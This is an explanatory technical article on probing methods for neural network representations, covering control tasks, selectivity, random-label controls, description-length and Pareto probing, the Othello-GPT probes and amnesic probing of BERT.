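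| Two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Even the ordinary linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right. Cover's count roughly explains why. If every occurrence of a word had the same activations, the probe would only have to fit one point per word, however long the text. Each ELMo layer has 1,024 activations per token, so a linear rule could fit arbitrary labels for about the thousand most common words, which make up most of an ordinary text. The real case is more complicated because context changes the activations and there are 45 labels instead of two.

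Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. The nonlinear probe can evidently memorise words much better, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task could come from memorisation, though these results don't prove that it does.

The probes' mistakes give a little more evidence. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment". But it often labelled singular proper nouns as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the hidden-layer probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun into a category that the network may not represent.

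### Which restrictions reduce memorisation?

Dropout was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity when Hewitt and Liang wrote. It sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step (40% in the results above). It made the linear probe somewhat more selective but made both nonlinear probes slightly less so. This may be because many activations carry information about which word is present, so losing some at random doesn't hide the word. Stopping training early also had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech.

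Restricting the probe's rank worked better. Hewitt and Liang replaced the probe's weight matrix W with a product of two smaller matrices,

W = LR,

where R reduces the activations to ten numbers and L turns those ten numbers into 45 scores. Thousands of nouns can share similar values of these ten numbers, so the restriction does little harm to the real task. Random labels give the probe no such pattern to exploit. For the nonlinear probes, the equivalent restriction is a smaller hidden layer. The paper gives its size as 10 beside the results and as 45 in the text, so the exact setting for those two rows is unclear.

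Using fewer training sentences also improved selectivity for parts of speech. A probe can learn what nouns have in common from a small sample, but it has to see a word to memorise its random label. A suitable weight penalty helped too, though Hewitt and Liang found no obvious way to choose its strength in advance. None of these methods stopped the linear probe from memorising, and at rank 10 it still scored 64.0% on the control task.

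The results are less favourable to simple probes on a harder task, finding each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations together with learned weights, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7.

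Dropout did help the bilinear probe on this task, increasing its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the best nonlinear probe was more accurate than the bilinear one (92.8% against 91.0%). They conclude that a bilinear rule can't extract some information about sentence structure. Selectivity can't be compared between the two tasks, because memorising one of three rules for each word is easier than memorising one of 45 labels.

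### How selectivity reverses the depth curve

The choice between accuracy and selectivity can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang compared both of ELMo's contextual layers with an untrained encoder, again using parts of speech. These are the results for linear probes, where the control accuracy is the difference between the other two columns:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
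|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probe accuracy falls by 0.6 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while selectivity rises by 5.4. Earlier studies had used the difference in accuracy to argue that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that a probe on layer 1 can identify the word more easily because that layer is closer to the input, and the word itself is a strong clue to its part of speech. The probe on layer 2 may have to rely more on what the network has computed from context.

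The reversal comes entirely from the control task. Real accuracy changes by less than a point across the three representations, while control accuracy varies by more than ten points, so the selectivity curve is almost the control curve inverted. This is good evidence that arbitrary labels are harder to memorise from layer 2, but much weaker evidence that layer 2 represents grammar better. There is a separate dispute about whether subtracting the control score is the right correction.

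The untrained encoder has random weights in the part that combines words with their context, but its input is ELMo's trained word vectors. A random layer can pass on a lot of information about each word, just as random layers helped the probes in Alain and Bengio's digit network. The encoder scores only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer, but that small gap doesn't necessarily mean the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

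Hewitt and Liang describe earlier experiments by Zhang and Bowman (2018) that support this explanation. When Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify nearby words, untrained encoders gave the best results. On parts of speech, trained and untrained encoders did almost equally well when the probes had plenty of training data, but the trained ones did clearly better when the probes had much less. Repeating the comparison with less training data for the probes is therefore another way to see what the network's training has added.

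Hewitt and Liang say that layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 for all their probes on both tasks, but for grammatical parents, their bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. This difference may only be noise, since their two reports of the probe's accuracy on layer 1 differ by 0.7 points. For the probe with a hidden layer, selectivity rose from −1.0 on layer 1 to 1.4 on layer 2, while accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.5%.

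*Model Internal Sleuthing* applies the same control to newer language models, assigning each word form a random class and measuring selectivity at every layer. It also subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from that of a probe with 64 hidden units, and interprets a negative result as a sign that the larger probe is picking up spurious correlations. That interpretation goes too far. In the ELMo results, the same subtraction gives 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5 even though the nonlinear probe was slightly better at the real task, because it was much better at memorising the random classes.

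Selectivity also depends on how long the probe trains and what text it uses. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) tested a nonlinear part-of-speech probe on RoBERTa. It scored 96% on the real task and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33 points. Surprisingly for a nonlinear probe, that matches Hewitt and Liang's best linear probe.

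This may be partly because Starace and colleagues trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real one. Memorising thousands of unrelated labels probably takes longer than learning 17 parts of speech, so more training might have reduced the selectivity. They also used a different treebank, and the best possible control score depends on how many of the test words appeared in the training data.

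### Random labels for each example

Many papers use a different control, where each example gets its own random label. A probe can't predict these labels on held-out data, however flexible it is. The label of a new example is independent of its activations and of everything in the training set, so

P(correct) = sum over classes c of P(probe predicts c) × P(label is c).

With D equally common classes, P(label is c) is 1/D for every class c. The probe's predicted probabilities add up to one, so its expected accuracy is 1/D. This argument holds for any number of weights or hidden layers.

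Two recent papers illustrate this with probes of very different capacity, both of which scored close to chance. Nabi's probe had more activations than examples, so it could have fitted any random labelling of its training set. Its held-out accuracy was 48.75%. *To See or To Please* (2026) probed three vision-language models with 1,000 examples, but first reduced the activations to 128 numbers. In each of five rounds, the probe trained on about 800 examples, far too many for it to fit a typical random labelling with only 128 inputs. Its accuracy averaged between 47.8% and 48.6% and never exceeded 53% at any layer.

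This control can still detect some errors, such as scoring the probe on its training examples. It can also detect copies of training examples in the test set if all copies of an example share a label. If a fifth of the test examples are copies and the probe has memorised their labels, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. If each copy gets its own random label, expected accuracy stays at 50% and the control doesn't detect the copies. Hewitt and Liang's task is useful because, by design, every occurrence of a word has the same label.

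Nabi cites Hewitt and Liang's warning that probes can memorise labels and offers the random-label probe as an answer. The random-label probe doesn't address that warning, because a probe that had memorised the typical words of each class would also score at chance when each example gets its own random label. Nabi has better evidence against overfitting: a simpler rule, based on the line between the two class averages, reached 99.75%, the same as the full probe. But that rule could also rely on vocabulary, as the high score of Nabi's word-based classifier suggests.

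*To See or To Please* uses random labels to address a different worry, that a probe might be able to separate any two kinds of input. Its probes distinguished inputs with the full image from "blind" inputs and from inputs with a noise image, with a best balanced accuracy of at least 99%. For the control, it randomly divided the full-image examples into two groups. This doesn't rule out the worry, because both groups contain the same kind of input. A better control would use two sets of images that differ in some irrelevant way, such as the camera that took them.

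### Other controls in recent papers

A permutation test also shuffles the labels across examples, but repeats this many times to see how often a shuffled score matches the real one. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes on a language model's activations to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Accuracy reached 100% at layer 32, and the permutation test gave p < 0.0002 with 5,000 shuffles. The paper attributes the entire separation to differences in task format. The test correctly showed that the activations were related to the labels, but it couldn't show which property of the tasks was responsible.

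*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use. As a control, it keeps the labels unchanged and compares this direction with random ones, on 100 prompts from each of two datasets. The random directions had an average AUC near 0.5 at every layer of six models. That average is uninformative. It would be 0.5 even if the classes were very easy to separate, because a random direction is equally likely to point either way, and reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2.

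The spread of the scores is more useful. The scores stayed close to 0.5, so most directions in these models separate the two datasets poorly. But this control involves no fitting, so it can't measure how much a probe could learn from its training examples. The paper's real directions came from separate pairs of contrasting prompts, and their success on two other datasets is stronger evidence that they didn't just result from memorised examples.

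| Paper | What is random | What the control can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang; Starace and colleagues; *Model Internal Sleuthing* | One label per word | Memorisation of words |
| Nabi; *To See or To Please* | One label per example | Leakage between training and test data |
| *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* | Labels shuffled across examples | Whether a score could be due to chance |
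| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | The probe's direction | Whether most directions separate the data |

None of the four 2026 papers in this table uses a control that would expose memorisation of recurring features, at least in the results described here. Their labels apply to whole prompts, so a control can't directly assign a random label to each word. It can instead assign one to anything that recurs across examples, such as a template, a topic or a source dataset.

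Nabi's examples, for instance, come from four datasets, two labelled as reasoning and two as factual recall. A control could pair each reasoning dataset with a recall dataset, in either of two ways, and train the probe to separate these arbitrary pairs. If the activations from each dataset form a tight cluster, the probe in effect has to label only four points, and by Cover's count it can produce all 16 labellings with 1,024 activations. The probe could then separate the arbitrary pairs almost perfectly, even on held-out questions. In that case, its score of 99.75% on the real labels would be poor evidence that the model distinguishes reasoning from recall.

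## Does limiting the probe's capacity settle what a layer represents?

Hewitt and Liang's experiments seem to favour small probes. Their linear probe, especially at rank 10, memorised far fewer random labels than the nonlinear probes and lost almost no accuracy at predicting parts of speech. If a probe can do little by itself, more of its score should come from the network. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations, as the next layer usually does first, so a label it can predict is already in a form that later layers could use directly.

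### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation holds about a label, they propose measuring mutual information, and any limit on the probe then makes the estimate worse. Suppose a probe q turns activations R into probabilities for a label Y. Its expected loss has two parts:

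loss(q) = H(Y|R) + KL(p‖q).

H(Y|R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the activations. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Therefore

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) ≥ H(Y) − loss(q).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the label, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest one. In the English data, a word's part of speech has an entropy of about 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's activations had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have shown only 3.11. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the network encodes the label or the probe has learned the task, because learning the task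 is how the probe measures the information.

The same definition leads them to doubt whether probing makes sense. By the data processing inequality, BERT's activations can't hold more information about the label than the sentence does. They can't hold less either if no two sentences produce the same activations. (Nikolaou and colleagues' similar result covers only decoder-only models, so it doesn't apply to BERT.) A perfect probe given the whole sentence's activations would therefore get the same score at every layer, and the score would measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

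Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how imperfect real probes are. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with varying numbers of layers and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations should determine which word is present, so they can't hold less information than a fixed vector for that word. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages. In Basque, for instance, the probe's loss was 0.36 bits on BERT and 0.29 on fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. So even with the strongest probes they could train, the results partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

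### Making the family part of the claim

One way to measure ease of extraction is Xu and colleagues' usable information, the reduction in loss that a stated family of predictors can obtain. Suppose a label has 1 bit of entropy. A large nonlinear probe extracts 0.95 bits from both layer 3 and layer 9, while a linear probe extracts 0.3 bits from layer 3 and 0.9 from layer 9. Both layers hold the information, but the network has made it more linearly accessible by layer 9. The claim that layer 9 represents the label better is incomplete without a stated probe family, because it is true for the linear family but false for the larger one.

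Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but say they know of no attempt to define it, except possibly by Xu and colleagues. They point out that defining it must involve more than counting a probe's layers, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

The definition leaves open which family of probes to use. The next layer also computes weighted sums of the activations, which supports using linear probes, but only roughly. That layer computes many such sums, applies a nonlinear function and passes the results on, so two later layers together can do what a probe with one hidden layer does. Linear probes are therefore about right for testing what a single unit could respond to, but too limited for testing what the rest of the network could extract.

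Specifying the probe family also doesn't remove the worry about memorisation. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed, arbitrary control label, and a linear probe predicted about 70% of these labels on held-out text. By Xu and colleagues' definition, the activations therefore contain linearly usable information about the labels, whereas Hewitt and Liang attribute the result to the probe.

### Control accuracy depends on the network too

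Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested Hewitt and Liang's interpretation in *Probing via Prompting*. If accuracy on random labels measures only the probe's ability to memorise, the same probe should score about the same whatever network it is attached to. Li and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values.

They used three methods. One was a linear probe on the last layer, and another was a nonlinear probe on a learned mixture of layers. The third, prompting, has no separate classifier. It keeps the model's weights fixed, learns 200 vectors to put in front of the text and takes the model's own next-token prediction as the answer. These are the accuracies for parts of speech and for a control task with one random label per word, in per cent:

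| Method | Trained, real task | Trained, control | Random, real task | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Always guessing the most common label would score 12.6% on the real task and 6.6% on the control. When the network was random, control accuracy fell for every method, by 13 points for the linear probe and 67 for prompting. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, probably because training makes words easier to tell apart.

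Some of the fall may come from slow fitting, since Li and colleagues trained every method for only one pass through the data. Random activations can still identify each word, so longer training might have recovered more of the labels. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite pattern, with higher control accuracy on the untrained encoder than on ELMo's trained layers, perhaps because the untrained encoder still received trained word vectors. In both studies, though, changing the network changed the control score.

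This is a problem for selectivity, which subtracts the control score as if it depended only on the probe. A layer that keeps words easy to identify gets a lower selectivity for that reason alone, even if it also represents grammar well. This may be why ELMo's second layer had higher selectivity than its first.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks on other grounds. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so it lacks the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

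The two controls also lead to different conclusions about which method to trust. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points, but on the random network it barely beats guessing the most common label. Li and colleagues favour the second result and conclude that prompting learns little by itself, which is too generous because the learned vectors work by steering the model's computation, and a random network gives them little to steer. On the trained model, the same method learned arbitrary labels well enough to get 74.5% of them right.

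### Counting the bits

One can include the difficulty of learning the probe in its score instead of fixing a capacity limit. Voita and Titov (2020) do this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure, called codelength, is the number of bits Alice must send so that Bob can reconstruct the labels exactly. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to obtain it. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used codelength to follow BERT's training.

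In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first t₁ labels Bob has no probe, so each of the K classes costs log₂K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels already sent and use them to encode the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has all n labels. With block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the codelength is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_{i+1}, given their activations),

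where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. After the first block, a probe encodes each label before training on it, so the whole sum is a series of held-out losses.

Suppose there are 800 labels in two equally common classes, with boundaries at 100, 200, 400 and 800. These are invented average losses for probes on two layers:

| Labels sent | Loss per label, layer A | Bits, layer A | Loss per label, layer B | Bits, layer B |
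|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 (no probe) | 100 | 1 (no probe) | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Total | | 260 | | 370 |

The last probes do equally well on both layers, so an ordinary comparison would show no difference. Layer B requires 110 more bits because its probe needed more examples to learn the rule.

Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the sort of probe that memorises easily. Layer 0 consists of the word vectors, before the network has combined them with context:

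| Layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, control | Thousand bits, parts of speech | Thousand bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels need a much longer code. Voita and Titov say that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not. But accuracy seems correct too. A random label depends only on the word, while a real part of speech can also depend on context, which layer 0 doesn't have. The random labels are therefore more predictable from word vectors, although they take far more examples to learn.

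A second version of the code sends the probe's weights explicitly and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. Starting from the same architecture, the probe on layer 0 kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real task, and 214 and 137 for the control. These counts roughly measure the capacity each task needs, without a preset limit.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. In all ten probe settings, the real task had a shorter code than the control at layer 0, but which of the two had higher accuracy depended on the setting. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 reversed between two random seeds, while their codelengths stayed well apart.

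Codelength's stability doesn't make it the right measure, however. Codelength and selectivity both aim to correct accuracy for what the probe contributes, but for parts of speech, layer 1 does better on codelength (96,000 bits against 115,000 for layer 2) and layer 2 does better on selectivity. Selectivity penalises layer 1 for making words easy to identify, but in the online code that same property may help the probe learn parts of speech from fewer examples.

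Codelength separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. For parts of speech, a probe on layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, while the online codelengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The two versions of the code mostly agreed. One exception was layer 2 on coreference, where the trained network had a slightly longer code than the random one under the version that sends the probe's weights, but a shorter code under the online version.

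### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Another option is to report results for many capacities. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train probes of varying complexity on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. The probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate form the representation's Pareto frontier. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity.

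They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which acts as a smoother version of rank. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffle the training labels and measure how many the probe can memorise.

The results weaken the case for preferring the simplest probe. At low complexity, the best representation for parts of speech was a one-hot encoding, which records only which word is present. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT at every nuclear norm. A lookup table that returns a word's label from the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech right. A very simple probe can't do much more than use the word's identity, so it scores best on whichever representation makes that identity most obvious.

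Pimentel and colleagues, however, train the one-hot word vectors together with the probe while keeping the other representations fixed. This gives the one-hot probe an adjustable entry for every word, an advantage that isn't reflected in the complexity measure because the nuclear norm is computed only from the final weight matrix. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the activations, as an L2 penalty does. Limiting the rank avoids this problem and gave similar results, so scale can't fully explain fastText's lead.

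They conclude that researchers should probe for harder labels. When they trained probes to recover the full grammatical structure of each English sentence, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, which had very little training data. The choice of task evidently mattered more than the probe's capacity.

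Pimentel and colleagues also point out that using description length still requires choosing a complexity measure. Any code for the probe's weights uses fewer bits for some weights than for others, and a researcher could choose the code to favour a particular kind of probe. The online code sends no weights, but its length still depends on the probe's architecture, starting weights and training algorithm.

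In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained probes with hidden layers of increasing capacity on an early layer of the model to predict the fraction of the task's time remaining, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. Even at high capacity, the probes trained on true labels did much better, and the team concludes that the layer itself makes progress readable.

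The shuffled-label control adds little if the scores come from held-out data, because no probe can predict shuffled labels there, whatever its capacity. Comparing small and large probes on the true labels would be more useful. If the score barely rises with capacity, the linear probe already extracts nearly everything that the larger ones can.

### Cues that a linear probe can read

No limit on a probe's capacity can stop it from using a simple cue that correlates with the label. For example, a set of 1,000 customer reviews might contain 500 complaints, with the word "refund" appearing in 95% of the complaints and 5% of the other reviews. If one activation records whether "refund" is present, a probe with a single nonzero weight scores 95%, misclassifying only the 25 complaints that lack the word and the 25 other reviews that contain it. Held-out reviews from the same source contain the same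 cue, so the probe scores about as well on them.

Restricting the probe can make it rely more on the cue. A probe limited to one direction will fit the one that lowers its loss most, which may well be the direction that encodes the cue. A larger probe could combine the cue with weaker evidence about what the review says. The one-hot results are an extreme case of the same tendency. In OLMo-2, the labels most predictable from word counts also became readable earliest.

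In the robot study, for example, a linear probe on layer 0 predicted the remaining time with an R² of 0.95, meaning it accounted for 95% of the variance. Bhardwaj and colleagues then changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, and left the images as they were. A robot that has nearly finished moving the pear has made no progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed. They infer that the probe relied on the images and ignored the instruction.

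The probe may have been unable to use any other kind of rule at that layer. In the paper's notation, layer 0 comes before the first transformer block, so the model hasn't yet combined the words with the images. Since the probe averages over all tokens, each token contributes separately to its score, and changing the noun can only shift that score by the same amount for every image. A rule that depends on whether the named object matches the one being moved would need the noun's effect to vary with the image.

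Bhardwaj and colleagues call a good score on ordinary held-out data weak decodability. Strong decodability requires the same probe, without refitting, to respond correctly when the relevant part of the input changes. To achieve strong decodability, they trained a new probe on layer 10 and added examples with swapped nouns, all labelled as having the whole task left to do. This probe responded to the swap as intended, but its R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33. Part of this drop came from moving to layer 10, where progress is harder to read.

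A probe can also succeed by detecting that the noun doesn't match the robot's movements, without measuring progress on the new task, because every swapped instruction has the same label. Testing whether it measures progress would require recordings in which the robot carries out the changed instruction, so that the correct label varies.

### Othello and the choice of labels

A linear probe can also miss information that the network encodes in a fairly simple way. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. The model is an eight-layer transformer trained only on lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", to predict a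 legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues asked whether the activations contained the state of the board, which the model never sees. Probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a random network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the activations represent the board, the representation does not have a simple linear form.

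Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These are the best accuracies they report at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Empty, black, white | 98.7% |
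| Linear | Empty, mine, yours | 99.6% |

The two-switch example explains the difference. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let r be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour is then p × r, where +1 means black. If the activations encode p and r separately, a linear probe can read either one but not their product, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute.

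The linear probe's poor score is close to what we would expect from a probe that can detect empty squares but can't tell the colours apart. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right for 53% + 47%/2, or about 76.5%, of squares. Nanda and colleagues report 75%, and Li and colleagues' figures imply a best accuracy of about 80%.

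The labels also change the depth curve. With black and white labels, linear accuracy stays between 74.4% and 75.0% over seven of the eight measured layers, so those layers appear to add nothing. With the relative labels, it rises from 90.9% to 99.6%. The first points of the two curves probably aren't comparable. Before the first layer, activations encode only the latest move and its position in the sequence, which couldn't determine 90.9% of a board, so the relative curve seems to start one layer later. The paper's random baseline of about 35% also looks too low, since guessing "empty" does better. Li and colleagues' baseline is more believable.

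Both probes found information that the model uses to predict moves. In both studies, the researchers edited the activations to change a disc's colour and checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues report an average of 2.72 wrong moves without an edit, 0.12 with an edit based on the nonlinear probe and 0.10 with one based on the linear probe. Researchers who strictly ruled out nonlinear probes would therefore have dismissed a real representation of the board.

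Other studies support the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) finds that in deeper Othello models, the linear encoding generally strengthens with depth. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report that all seven learned the board layout.

Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a model through their choice of labels. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the squared distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's formula. A linear probe would fit squared distance exactly but distance only imperfectly. Whether the network represents distance linearly therefore depends on which quantity one considers natural.

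In Othello-GPT, the large gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was a clue that the labels might be wrong. Fitting one linear probe to black's turns and another to white's would have closed most of that gap without any new labels, because "mine" always means "black" on black's turns and "white" on white's.

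## Does the network use what the probe can read?

When researchers edited the board state in Othello-GPT's activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so the model evidently uses the information those probes read. Most probing studies include no such experiment. A probe works on a copy of the activations, so its score would be the same even if no later layer used that information.

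Researchers often take a high probe curve as support for three different claims, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The label can be read at this layer | Score a probe on held-out inputs and compare it with an untrained baseline |
| The network computed the label for a purpose | Train the same network on a task where the label is useless, then probe again |
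| Later layers depend on the label | Change or remove the label's information in the running network and measure the effect on its outputs |

### Labels that the task doesn't need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks need the properties that probes can read from them. Its networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier work had shown that probes could read the tense of the main verb from such networks, which might suggest that the networks need tense for the task.

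They therefore selected 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Since tense never varies in this data, it can't help a network choose between the three answers. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, and then repeated this for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations, where guessing scores 50%:

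| Label | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, label constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, label constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the label useless changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row. Most of the accuracy for tense came from the pretrained word vectors, which already distinguish "walk" from "walked".

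These results show only that the probe scores about the same whether or not tense could have helped the network. The ordinary networks may still use tense. The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so their scores don't measure how well a linear probe could read tense, but the comparison between networks is still fair. The rules for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with an existing set of tense labels only 89% of the time, so the selected sentences probably still varied in tense.

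Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem with an artificial task. Each example is a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the correct answer depends only on whether both strings start with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, where it had no relation to the answer. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. With smaller networks, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the task stayed about the same, so networks may keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity. A recurrent network with random weights might also pass on the "c", so the probe's success doesn't show that the network learned to keep it.

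### Removing a label step by step

To test whether later layers depend on a label, researchers can remove it from the activations and let the network continue from there. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with iterative nullspace projection. Suppose a fitted probe has a weight vector w, and ŵ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Projecting out the probe's direction replaces the activations h with

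h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The old probe now gives every input the same score, but a new probe may still find the label along another direction. The full procedure is:

1. Fit a linear probe to the activations.
2. Project out its direction, or one direction per class if there are several classes.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
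5. Run the network with all these directions removed, and compare its outputs with those after removing the same number of random directions.

One round isn't always enough. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The noise is normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first activation and 1 in the second. The best probe weights the first activation four times as heavily because it is less noisy, and is right 98.7% of the time. After projecting out the direction (4, 1), the class averages still differ along the one remaining direction, and a new probe is right 77% of the time. A second round removes that direction too, which brings accuracy down to 50%.

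With equal noise, one round would have been enough, because the best probe would have pointed along the line between the averages. For two classes, a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than constant guessing whenever the class averages differ. This follows from the same slope calculation as in the two-switch example.

### What BERT loses

Elazar and colleagues removed information about six linguistic labels from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In this test, BERT could see each word in the input, so its accuracy before removal was about 94%.

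| Label | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, label removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
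| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the rest of the network doesn't need. Probes detect them far better than guessing, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. The two part-of-speech rows show the opposite, since removing those labels did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for dependencies is nearly uninterpretable because BERT has only 768 activations per word, so removing any 738 directions leaves only 30 for predicting words.

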